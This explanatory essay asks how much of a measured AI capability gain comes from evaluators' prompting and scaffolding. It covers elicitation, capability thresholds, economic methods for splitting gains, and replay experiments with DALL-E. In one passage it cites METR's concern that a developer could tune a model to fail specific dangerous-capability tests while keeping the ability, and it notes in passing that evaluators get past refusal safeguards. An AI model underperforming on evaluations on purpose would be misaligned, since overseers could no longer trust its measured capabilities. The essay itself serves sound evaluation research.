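# How much of a measured AI capability gain comes from the evaluator's prompting, and what this means for capability thresholds

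## What does a capability score measure besides the model?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. AI developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests on new models, often to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They usually report a score, such as the percentage of tasks the model completed. The score depends on both the model and how the testers set it to work. For example, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a standard collection of software problems. The model fixed about 33% of them with a simple setup, while the best public setup built on the same model fixed 62.2%.

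Testers get better over time at writing instructions for models and building software around them. When a new model outscores its predecessor, some of the gain may come from these improvements rather than from the model, and no one can tell how much from the two published scores alone. This matters because developers have committed to stronger safeguards once their models reach a stated level of ability, and scores are a large part of the evidence on whether a model has reached it.

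### Prompts, scaffolds and elicitation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". In an evaluation, the testers choose most of those conditions.

The most obvious factor besides the model is the prompt, the input that the model processes to produce its output. It contains the task and usually some general instructions about what form the answer should take, whether to plan before acting, and whether to check the result. For a multiple-choice question there may be little else to decide, but many of the tests that matter for safety are longer. In a common cybersecurity format, the model has to find a string of text, the "flag", hidden somewhere in a target computer system, which can take dozens of steps.

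A language model cannot take those steps alone, because it only produces text. If the text is a command, another program has to run it, collect the output, add that to the model's input and call the model again. This program is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and decides when to call it again. The simple setup that reached 33% was a scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. It stopped the model after 50 messages, and when the conversation grew too long for the model to read, it deleted the oldest messages other than the instructions. Changing any of these choices can raise or lower the score.

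Evaluators use the word elicitation for all the work done after training to bring out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives five examples: prompts that encourage strategic thinking or splitting a task into parts; access to tools such as a command line or the internet; generating several answers and choosing the best; a scaffold that leads the model through rounds of revision or decision; and arrangements in which several copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) also lists fine-tuning, which is additional training on a particular kind of task, and getting past the safeguards that make a model refuse. These methods overlap. AISI describes a scaffold as a set of tools, a prompting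 procedure and some error handling, so a good part of any scaffold is prompts.

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) would have. The benefit varies widely by task and technique, but even a fivefold increase in training compute would be expensive.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers obtained and the score better elicitation would obtain from the same model. The 29 points between 33% and 62.2% are an elicitation gap that could be measured because somebody built a better scaffold. Nobody can measure the gap that remains above 62.2% without knowing the best possible elicitation. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the ceiling that a well-motivated user might reach.

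### Why evaluators tune their prompts

Success on a test is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure, even when every model gets the same plain prompt. A model that solves a task by its own work can do that task, but one that fails may lack the skill, or may have misread the instructions, lacked a tool or run out of time. A score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do, at least when the model has not memorised the answers or exploited a flaw in the grading. If a developer treats a poorly prompted score as a ceiling, it may release the model with light safeguards, and a user with a better prompt could then get more out of it than the testers did.

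METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, gives this reasoning in more detail in its elicitation guidelines. People outside the developer's control may modify a model, for instance after stealing it or after the developer has published it. Even when they cannot, many users will try many approaches on a widely used model, and it is hard to predict how much clever prompting and tooling might achieve. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

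METR also proposes a way to decide which failures to count against a model. It calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, and tells evaluators to repair it, even during the final test. For example, the agent's code might accidentally cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might submit its answer unchecked with plenty of its allowance unused. A model that reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept has a "real" limitation, and the failure counts if an honest attempt to overcome it during preparation does not work. This approach is sensible but leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement, and METR described it as informed guesswork that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

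The limit on computing per task is the simplest case of the lower-bound problem, because it is a single number that the evaluator sets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) varied how many tokens (word fragments) an agent could read and write before the test stopped. One of AISI's simulated computer networks takes a human expert an estimated 20 hours to complete, and no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models that could succeed with more. AISI treats a score that is still rising when testing stops as a lower bound.

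This conflicts with another use of evaluations, which is comparing models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Japan, says that grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. An evaluator looking for each model's best performance will therefore write different prompts for different models. That is good practice for finding out what a model can do, but it means that the difference between two models' scores also reflects the difference between their prompts.

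### Development and test sets

Tuning prompts can also push a score too high. An evaluator who tries a hundred prompts on the same fifty tasks will probably find one that suits those fifty by chance, through hints or habits that don't help on other tasks. The score then overstates the model's ability on tasks of that kind, so it can't be treated as a lower bound.

The standard remedy, taken from machine learning, is to tune prompts on one group of tasks, the development set, and measure the reported score on a separate group, the test set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using roughly 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement, plus a further two to five tasks for early experiments by hand, with no task in more than one group. It counts tuning on the test set among the most common and consequential mistakes in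 elicitation. According to METR, a much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a warning sign, particularly if the model also fails in different ways on the two.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. AISI asks that the ability indicate a potentially severe risk and that evaluators be able to test for it. One example would be the ability to remove an obstacle that currently stops an inexperienced person from causing mass harm. AISI aims to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and decide in advance which results count as above it. Developers set their own thresholds in documents called safety frameworks, which commit them to particular protective measures when a model reaches a threshold.

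METR (2024) published an example of the whole process, from elicitation to a recommended level of protection. The evaluator does the elicitation on development tasks, runs the model on the test tasks and combines the results into an overall score. The recommended level of protection depends on that score and on how fast it has been rising, so in a scheme like this the difference between successive models directly affects the decision.

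Thresholds have already affected releases, sometimes without a clear finding that a model had crossed one. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is consistent with treating scores as lower bounds on capability, since a low score does not rule out much unless the evaluators tried hard to get a higher one.

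This raises two separate questions: how much of the gain between two models comes from prompting, and whether that matters when deciding if a model has crossed a threshold. Even if most of the gain comes from prompting, one could argue that it doesn't matter for that decision, because a dangerous ability is dangerous no matter who elicited it. Someone forecasting when the next model will cross the threshold has a stronger reason to separate the two sources of improvement, since models and prompting may improve at different rates.

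### Levels and gains

A level is one model's score under some set of prompts. A gain is the difference between two models' scores. The 33% and 62.2% at the beginning are two levels of a single model, and it is tempting to conclude from so wide a spread that prompting must account for much of the progress from one model to the next. That doesn't follow. Take two invented models, each tested with a plain setup and a tuned one:

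| | Plain prompts | Tuned prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 20% | 50% |
| Newer model | 30% | 60% |

Suppose tuned prompts raise the scores of two models by 30 points each, and the newer model scores 10 points higher than the older one when both get the same prompts. If evaluators tested the older model with plain prompts a year ago and the newer one with tuned prompts today, the published gain would be 40 points, 30 of them from the prompts. Tuning has the same effect on each model's score in both comparisons, but it adds to the measured gain only when the prompting changes between the two tests.

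A small prompting effect can also account for most of a measured gain when the gain is small. If tuning the prompts adds only four points to either model's score, and the newer model scores one point higher than the older one on the same prompts, then comparing the older model on plain prompts with the newer one on tuned prompts shows a gain of five points, four of which come from prompting.

In these examples, tuning helps both models equally, but it may help real models unequally. If tuned prompts took the newer model in the table to 75%, the gain would be 10 points with plain prompts and 25 with tuned ones, and the extra 15 would appear only when the new model and the new prompts were combined. AISI found evidence of this pattern for computing, with newer models gaining more from extra tokens than older ones. It measured progress in cybersecurity by the length of task, in human working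 time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. So there is no single correct figure for the gain, even when both models are tested under the same conditions. Prompts and scaffolds may not behave like tokens, however. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, started from the opposite hypothesis, that the most capable models would show the smallest differences between scaffolds.

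*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites work by Ndzomga (2026) on 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict but left the order of the systems stable. Stable rankings help somewhat in choosing the best model, but they are less useful for measuring gains, because two models can keep their order while the gap between their scores doubles.

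Readers comparing two published scores often cannot tell which of these situations applies. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best scores on public leaderboards almost always come from different scaffolds, so a line through them mixes progress in models with progress in scaffolds. Academic papers frequently omit the settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined the full text of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem at length before answering, and found that only 111 disclosed whether the mode was on. They argue that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about one test configuration.

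A developer who tests each model once, at release, with the best prompts available at the time has two of the four scores in a table like the one above: the older model with the older prompts and the newer model with the newer prompts. Dividing the gain between the model and the prompts requires obtaining or estimating at least one of the other two scores.

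## How do economists separate what a technology adds from what its users' adjustment adds?

Firms that bought computers usually changed how their staff worked at about the same time, so economists trying to measure what the computers added had the same problem as a developer who has tested each model only once, at release. *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) gives the example of American banks in the 1980s. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers, personal computers let staff on the branch floor sell mortgages and insurance directly, and regional managers could monitor branches from a distance. The banks cut much of their branch management and reassigned the remaining work. Their accounts from before and after show the combined effect of the two changes, but not what the computers would have achieved in a bank that kept its old jobs, or what the new jobs would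 have achieved without the computers.

### Growth accounting

The oldest method is growth accounting, for which Robert Solow laid the foundation in 1957. It starts from the growth of output, subtracts the part that growth in measured inputs can explain, and treats the remainder as growth in productivity:

output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth) + residual

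Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment, and labour's share is the part of the value of output that goes to workers. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and that labour's share is 70%, with the other 30% going to the owners of capital. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves a residual of 1.1 points.

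Economists can't observe what output would have been with more machines and the same workers, so they use the shares to infer it from prices. In a competitive market, a firm keeps buying machines until the last one adds only as much as it costs, so what firms pay for an input indicates how much a little more of it would add. This inference fails when firms have market power, or when doubling every input more than doubles output. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* describes a test of this. If the residual measures only productivity, a shift in demand for the product should not change it, but in a great many industries it did.

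The residual contains whatever raises output without appearing among the measured inputs. It includes better organisation of work and every measurement error, which is why economists have called it a "measure of our ignorance". "Technology" is a misleading name for it, because a computer that a firm has bought is capital, and its contribution belongs in the capital term.

In 1987 Solow remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Part of the explanation is that an input with a small share of output can't contribute much to growth in this equation, however fast it grows. Even in the British workplaces that Bloom and colleagues studied from 1995 to 2003, the average stock of information technology (IT) was worth only about 1% of a year's gross output, while IT per hour worked grew by about 22% a year. With a share of 1%, that adds about 0.2 percentage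 points to annual growth.

Studies of individual firms, however, found that IT was associated with more additional output than its share would imply. Bloom and colleagues cite one explanation, from Brynjolfsson and Hitt: firms that buy IT also invest in reorganising, and this investment doesn't appear in the accounts. A researcher who compares firms only by their IT will therefore attribute some of the benefit of reorganising to IT.

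### The productivity J-curve

The missing investment also affects when the benefits appear. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit a year. For one year, five of them redesign procedures and train their colleagues instead. Output falls to 95 while the firm still pays 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The five workers produced a better way of working, but the accounts do not list it as an asset. The next year they return to their old jobs, the new procedures raise output to 108, and measured productivity rises by almost 14%. If the accounts had counted the new procedures as an investment worth five units, measured productivity would not have fallen in the first year and would have risen less in the second. Part of that rise would be the return on the investment.

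*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) is named for this pattern of error. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms are building up unmeasured assets and too high once those assets start to raise output. The error in growth disappears once firms invest at a steady rate. Reaching that point can take a long time; manufacturers needed about a generation to rearrange their factories around electric power.

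Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the hidden investment. If firms that buy a dollar's worth of computers tend to be worth several dollars more to investors, the excess should reflect the accompanying training, software and procedures, plus the cost of installing everything. In a revised version of the paper, they estimate that counting such assets for computer hardware and software puts the level of US productivity 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

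These estimates assume that investors value firms correctly. If investors pay extra for a firm because it has little competition, or because they are too optimistic about computers, the method would count some of that extra as hidden investment. Economists still need some independent evidence of this kind, because they can't tell the early part of a J-curve from a disappointing technology by a fall in measured productivity alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that disappointing technology could also explain the weak productivity growth of the 2010s, a view the economist Robert Gordon has defended.

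Published test scores leave out a comparable investment, the staff time that went into the prompts.

### Complements

Even with perfect accounts, one would still need to know how far the benefit of computers depends on reorganisation. Economists treat this as a question about complements, two inputs each of which raises output more when there is more of the other. Suppose a firm can buy computers, reorganise its work, do both or do neither, with these outputs:

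| | Old organisation | New organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No computers | 100 | 101 |
| Computers | 103 | 112 |

Computers add 3 under the old organisation and 11 under the new one. The difference, 8, is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when the firm makes both changes. Write F(1,0) for output with computers only, F(0,1) for output with reorganisation only, and F(1,1) and F(0,0) for output with both and with neither. The two changes are complements if

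F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0) > 0

and here the sum is 112 − 103 − 101 + 100 = 8. If it were negative, the changes would be substitutes, each making the other less useful. If it were zero, each would add the same amount whether or not the firm made the other.

This condition comes from the theory that Milgrom and Roberts (1990) applied to firms in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*. Their method doesn't need output to change smoothly with each input, which matters because many business decisions, such as whether to reorganise a department, are discrete.

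The theory also explains why firms may reject profitable changes. Suppose the computers cost the equivalent of 4 units of output and the reorganisation costs 2. A manager who tries only the computers gains 3 units at a cost of 4, and one who tries only the reorganisation gains 1 at a cost of 2. Each trial loses 1 unit, although making both changes together would gain 12 at a cost of 6. Similarly, a new prompting method that does almost nothing for the current model may help the next one a lot.

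Two inputs can count as complements on one scale but not on another. If computers alone raise output from 100 to 110, reorganisation alone does the same, and the two together raise it to 121, the interaction is 1 unit of output. In percentage terms it is zero, because each change adds 10% with or without the other. Economists often work with logarithms of output, which measure proportional changes, so their results can differ from a calculation in plain units when the interaction is small. In the table above, the interaction is positive on both scales.

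### Dividing the gain

The firm in the table gained 12 units by making both changes, but the share credited to the computers depends on which change economists count first. If they count the computers first, they credit the computers with the 3-unit rise from 100 to 103 and the reorganisation with the 9-unit rise from 103 to 112. If they count the reorganisation first, they credit it with the 1-unit rise from 100 to 101 and the computers with the 11-unit rise from 101 to 112. The change counted second is credited with the interaction of 8 units as well as its own separate effect.

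Both calculations are correct. The 3 is what the computers would have added without the reorganisation, and the 11 is what the reorganised firm would lose without the computers. Readers can easily miss the choice of order in a published split. For example, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) counts the new model first and the new prompts second, so it attributes any interaction to the prompts.

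A common way to avoid choosing an order is to average each change's contribution over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a group's winnings among its members. The computers' share is the average of 3 and 11, which is 7, and the reorganisation's share is the average of 9 and 1, which is 5. With two changes, each one's share always equals its separate effect plus half the interaction, here 3 + 4 and 1 + 4.

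The Shapley averages add up to the whole gain and don't depend on which change is counted first. But they divide the 8 units of interaction by convention and don't show where those units came from. Installing the computers would not raise this firm's output by 7, whether or not it had already reorganised. The averages can also hide how much a firm would gain from computers alone. Suppose a second firm produces 100 with neither change, 107 with computers only, 105 with reorganisation only and 112 with both. Its Shapley values are also 7 and 5, but its interaction is zero, so it would gain the full 7 from computers without reorganising, while the first firm would gain only 3. Since the Shapley values are the same for both firms, it is better to report the separate effects and the interaction (3, 1 and 8 for the first firm) and to add the averages only if somebody needs a single split.

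More changes make this harder. Three changes, such as computers, reorganisation and training, can be made in six different orders, and calculating the average across them requires the output of all eight combinations.

Growth accounting largely avoids the problem by working in small steps. If computers and organisation each change by a tiny amount in a month, the interaction for that month is the product of two tiny numbers, which is small enough to ignore. Adding up the months gives a split based on the path the firm actually took. This doesn't help with a change that happens all at once, such as replacing one model with another.

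### What firm data can show

All these calculations need the four outputs, but ordinary firm data usually include only two. Lin (2025) points out in *Learning to Prompt* that researchers normally observe what a firm produced with old machines and old labour, and what it produced after changing both. For the firm in the table, those outputs are 100 and 112.

Filling in the table from different firms can mislead, because firms choose whether to buy computers and whether to reorganise, and those that choose differently also differ in other ways. Suppose computers always add 3 to output and reorganisation always adds 1, so there is no interaction and an ordinary firm with both would produce 104. Suppose also that the firms that make both changes have exceptionally good managers, who would raise output by 8 even without the changes. A researcher who averages each group's output will get the same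 numbers as in the table, 100, 103, 101 and 112, and calculate an interaction of 8 that does not exist.

Selection can also hide a real interaction. Firms that buy computers without reorganising may have businesses that suit computers unusually well, perhaps because they process a lot of standard forms. Their results would then exaggerate what computers alone would do for a typical firm, making the estimated interaction too low. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, showed that the direction of the error depends on how the unobserved benefits of each practice are correlated across firms and on whether the practices really are complements, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

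Economists have two main tests for complements. In a performance test, they check whether firms that combine two practices produce more than the practices' separate effects would predict. In an adoption test, which doesn't use output data, they check whether firms that use one practice are more likely to use the other, after controlling for circumstances that might encourage both. If the practices are complements and managers make good decisions, firms should tend to use them together.

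*Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* (Masschelein and Moers, 2020) shows that if every firm chose the best practices for its circumstances, performance data would contain no information about the benefit of those practices, because there would be no firms with the wrong combination to compare. A performance test therefore depends on some firms making mistakes, while an adoption test depends on enough of them choosing well. In simulations, the adoption test gave about the right number of false positives and could still detect real complements when many firms chose badly. The performance test gave too many false positives and missed more of the real complements as firms' choices improved. Both tests can give wrong results when the researcher overlooks something that encourages both practices. For example, an unpredictable market might lead a firm to delegate decisions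 and also to change how it pays its managers, even if neither practice helps the other.

Masschelein and Moers recommend the adoption test for most data on firms. It is less useful for dividing a gain, because it can show that an interaction exists but not how large it is in units of output. Getting a number like the 8 in the table requires performance data, despite their problems.

Bloom and colleagues made one of the more careful attempts to measure this. They asked why productivity growth sped up in the United States after 1995, mostly in industries that make or use a lot of IT, while European firms could buy the same equipment at similar prices but saw no such speedup. One possibility was that American firms managed their staff in ways that made IT more useful. To separate this from other differences between the American and European economies, they compared American-owned workplaces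 with others inside the United Kingdom. They had data on more than 11,000 workplaces, of which about 8% were American-owned and 31% belonged to multinationals from other countries.

In industries that use IT intensively, doubling a workplace's IT was associated with 4.9% higher productivity in American-owned workplaces and 1.2% in others. (These figures multiply the effect of a 1% increase by 100. Compounding gives about 3.5% and 0.9%, nearly the same ratio.) In other industries, there was no clear difference between the two groups. American-owned workplaces also had considerably more IT per employee than those of other multinationals, which is the kind of difference an adoption test is meant to detect.

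American firms might have bought the British workplaces that already used IT best, so Bloom and colleagues used takeovers to check for this kind of selection. Before a takeover, workplaces that American firms later bought got no more from their IT than those that other multinationals later bought. Afterwards, they got significantly more. This is good evidence against the simplest form of selection, although American buyers could still have been better at spotting workplaces that were about to improve. A new owner also changes many things at once, so the takeovers don't show that management was the cause.

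Bloom and colleagues therefore needed a measure of management. An influential 2002 study by Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt had measured work organisation with three questions on teamwork, two on who decides the pace and methods of work, and one on employee involvement. According to Bloom and colleagues, it found that internal organisation, along with factors such as workers' skills, was important in getting significant returns from IT. Bloom and colleagues surveyed firms in seven European countries about how they hired, promoted, paid and dismissed people. American firms scored higher, and firms with higher scores got more from their IT. Once the researchers allowed for this link, American ownership no longer made a significant difference to the return on IT.

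They then estimated how much of the American lead these differences might explain. IT was growing at about 22% a year in both the United States and Europe, and the extra American return was about 3.7 percentage points per doubling of IT. Together these imply roughly 0.8 points of extra productivity growth a year in IT-intensive industries. Those industries employ about half the workforce, so the effect on the whole economy would be about 0.4 points. This is about half the difference between American and European productivity growth, which was at least 0.8 points a year. The estimate makes the big assumption that results from American-owned workplaces in Britain apply to the entire American economy. Almost all of the 0.4 points also comes from multiplying growth in IT by the extra return that management brings, so it would be as reasonable to credit the gain to IT as to management.

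Other studies differ on whether complements of this kind are common. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012) followed 189 firms' adoption of personnel software over 11 years and found it greatest among firms that also used performance pay and analysed data about their staff. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* used a large national sample of workplaces and found no reliable sign that computers and reorganisation were complements after correcting for unobserved differences between workplaces. However, it may have picked up only short-run effects, which is a serious limitation if adjustment takes as long as the J-curve suggests. Ennen and Richter reviewed research on complements in firms and found mixed evidence on individual organisational and personnel practices. Complements between computers and work organisation are therefore plausible, and well supported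 in some places, but there is no general estimate of their size that could be applied to another technology.

Athey and Stern show that researchers can estimate the interaction between practices properly if they observe outside influences that lead some firms to change one practice for reasons unrelated to how much they stand to gain. *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay* uses tax differences between Canadian regions, which make performance pay more attractive in some places than in others, and finds that performance pay and delegating decisions to employees are complements. Such influences are hard to find, and it is usually debatable whether they affect only one of the practices. With AI models, a researcher who has kept the old prompts and still has access to the old model can obtain the missing combinations more directly, by running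 the old prompts on the new model and the new prompts on the old model.

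## How much of the gain from a better model comes from ordinary users changing their prompts?

Replay means running prompts written for one model on another. The model effect is the gain from running the old prompts on the new model instead of the old one. The prompting effect is the further gain from switching to prompts written for the new model.

Replaying old prompts is much easier than testing a bank's new computers with its old jobs, because a prompt is text that a researcher can resubmit word for word. This only works if the company running the old model hasn't changed it in the meantime.

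Jahani and colleagues used replay in two experiments on image generators. Prompting accounted for 48% of the gain from a better generator in one experiment and 7% in the other. Lin used replay to study regular customers of another image generator and attributed 73% of the change to prompts, but that figure measures something other than quality.

### Copying an image

In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues recruited people online and showed each of them one of 15 pictures, such as an architectural photograph or a piece of graphic design. Participants wrote prompts to make an image generator reproduce the picture as closely as possible. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others to its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which one they had. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. The researchers paid them $4, plus $8 if their best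 image ranked in the top fifth. The generators did not retain earlier attempts, so each prompt had to work by itself. The final sample of 1,893 people included a third group, whose prompts were automatically rewritten.

The researchers scored the images with CLIP, a neural network that converts a picture into a long list of numbers. Pictures with similar looks and content get similar lists, and the researchers measured how close two lists were by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Because the same prompt produces a different image each time, they generated ten images per prompt and averaged their similarity to the target.

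Images from DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than those from DALL-E 2 users (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. DALL-E 3 users also wrote 24% longer prompts. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the words in both groups, which suggests that the extra words were description rather than padding. DALL-E 3 users were also more likely to keep their previous prompt and refine it.

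Jahani and colleagues later ran each group's prompts on both generators, including the original combinations in case either generator had changed. The DALL-E 2 prompts scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, a model effect of 51% of the total gain. On DALL-E 3, the prompts written for it scored another 0.0079 higher than those written for DALL-E 2, a prompting effect of 48%. (The researchers estimated each effect separately, so the two don't quite add up to the total.)

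The 48% figure is much less precise than it looks. The prompting effect compares prompts written by different people, some of whom were better at the task. Those differences cancel out in the model effect, which compares the same prompts on two generators. If the two sets of prompts were equally good, a prompting effect at least this large would appear about 2.4% of the time (p = 0.024), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. Holding the model effect at 0.0084, prompting could account for anything from about a tenth to nearly two thirds of the gain.

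Participants may also not have learned all of it during the experiment. Nobody had seen an output before writing the first prompt, so the two groups' first prompts could differ only by chance. In the preprint, Jahani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the gap between the groups. The fitted gap is about 0.013 on the first attempt and widens by 0.0010 with each further attempt. One would expect the gap to widen if people were learning to use the better generator. But the first gap is already larger than the average model effect of 0.0084, so the DALL-E 3 group may have happened to write better prompts from the start. The estimate is too rough to be sure, but calculating the prompting effect separately for each attempt would help.

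The choice of measure affects the split less. With DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to match human perception more closely, the split was 54% model and 45% prompting. With CLIP scores standardised within each picture and attempt, it was 43% model and 56% prompting.

### Counting the prompts first

These percentages all count the new generator first and the new prompts second. The replay of DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2 makes it possible to calculate the split in the other order. Here are all four average scores, measured from the lowest:

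| | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

With the old generator, the new prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the old ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.56). Counting the prompts first therefore credits them with 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the generator with the remaining 0.0144, or 88%. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives the generator 70% and the prompts 30%. The interaction between the new generator and the new prompts is 0.0060, or 37% of the gain.

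These alternative figures depend on the sign of a very small number, the 0.0020 change in DALL-E 2's score from the new prompts. The preprint reports this change as positive. However, it also reports what appears to be the same comparison as −0.033 standard deviations (p = 0.45), without making clear which prompts' score was subtracted from which. If the new prompts lowered DALL-E 2's score by 0.0020, the generator's share would be 112% with the prompts counted first and 82% on the Shapley average. A share above 100% would mean that the new prompts slightly lowered scores when used with the old generator.

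"Half" is therefore one of several defensible answers. It is the right one for a firm that wants to know how much of the gain it would miss if it upgraded but kept its old prompts. For a firm that can't upgrade and is deciding whether to copy the prompts that DALL-E 3 users write, the relevant figure is the 12%, though the true effect may well be zero.

A significant effect on one generator and an insignificant one on the other don't establish that the two effects differ, and Jahani and colleagues report no test of the difference (the interaction). Their other figures suggest that it is probably significant. The model effect for the old prompts has a p-value below one in a hundred million, which implies a standard error of at most about 0.0015. If the model effect for the new prompts is about as precise, the interaction of 0.0060 is nearly three standard errors from zero. This calculation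 is rough, but it supports their view that longer prompts help mainly when the generator can act on the extra detail.

### Designing a logo

The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, used the same website, pay and generators but gave participants no picture to copy. Each of the 1,857 participants had to create the best possible logo from a short brief for an imaginary client, such as a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its beer labels.

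Because the task had no correct answer, Jahani and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, choose the better of two logos for the same brief in nearly 21 million comparisons. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each logo's strength from its wins and losses. Logos by DALL-E 3 users scored 0.8075 higher on average than those by DALL-E 2 users. On the method's usual logarithmic scale, an average DALL-E 3 logo would beat an average DALL-E 2 logo about 69% of the time.

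Replay attributed 92.7% of this gain to the generator and 7.2% to the prompts, and the prompting effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Counting the prompts first gives a similar split, with almost all of the gain coming from the generator, because DALL-E 3 prompts changed the strength of DALL-E 2's logos by only 0.0125. Participants again wrote prompts about 25% longer for DALL-E 3, but the longer prompts made little difference to the judge's assessments.

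Jahani and colleagues conclude that adapting prompts matters most when a task has a fixed goal. This is plausible, because someone copying a picture needs control over every detail, while a capable generator can fill in the details of a logo in many acceptable ways. But prompting's share of the gain can also be smaller because the model's contribution is larger. The prompting effect was about 0.09 standard deviations for copying and 0.04 for logos, while the model effect was about 0.10 for copying and 0.53 for logos. Standard deviations on two such different scales are only loosely comparable, but the better generator's larger effect on logos seems to explain most of the difference between prompting's 48% share for copying and its 7% share for logos.

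The scoring may also have contributed. The researchers asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs of logos, but people often disagreed, and for several briefs their agreement was close to chance. The researchers took this as a reason to rely on the language model's judgements, which they regard as a reasonable proxy. But a judge that mostly rewards polished drawing would favour DALL-E 3 whatever the prompt asked for, and could miss a logo that served the client better. There was only one experiment of each kind, and each was scored differently, so it is hard to separate the effect of a fixed goal from the effect of the scoring.

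### Automatic rewriting

Software can do some of the work of adapting prompts for the user. By default, OpenAI's service used the language model GPT-4 to rewrite every DALL-E 3 prompt, usually adding detail, before the image generator received it. In both experiments, a third group of participants used DALL-E 3 with this rewriting turned on, without knowing about it.

In the copying task, GPT-4's rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the gain from the better generator (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). Participants whose prompts it rewrote still did better than DALL-E 2 users, but by only 0.0069. GPT-4 often added things that were not in the target picture or changed the meaning of an instruction. Prompt length did not differ significantly between the two DALL-E 3 groups in the preprint, so the participants with rewritten prompts seem to have made a similar effort but gained less from it.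 In the logo task, rewriting raised the gain by 3.2%, which is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −5.6% to 12.1%).

Jahani and colleagues infer that automatic rewriting can't generally replace users' own adaptation. But they tested only one rewriter, which couldn't see the target picture and wasn't instructed to help copy it. A program that could see the target and compare its attempts with it might do much better.

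The size of the gain also depends on what counts as the model. If DALL-E 3 means OpenAI's default product, with the rewriting on, the gain in the copying task was 0.0069 rather than 0.0164. In the main DALL-E 3 group, the researchers added a hidden instruction to leave prompts alone, but GPT-4 still changed some of them, although less often and less heavily. The 51% model effect therefore reflects the image generator combined with GPT-4's remaining rewrites.

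### Would users be expected to make more effort?

Jahani and colleagues also offer a small mathematical theory of why people adapt. The quality of the output, Q, depends on the generator's capacity θ (theta), the user's skill s and the effort x that the user puts into prompting:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Quality rises with all three but never quite reaches 1, a perfect copy. Each unit of effort costs the user k, so the user chooses the x that makes Q − kx as large as possible. The best choice is the point where a little more effort would add exactly as much quality as it costs:

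θs · exp(−θsx) = k, which gives x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

This holds if θs is greater than k; otherwise no effort is worth making. Substituting x* into the first equation gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs), so a better generator always leads to better output. It does not always lead to more effort. Differentiating x* with respect to θ gives

dx*/dθ = [1 − ln(θs/k)] / (θ²s)

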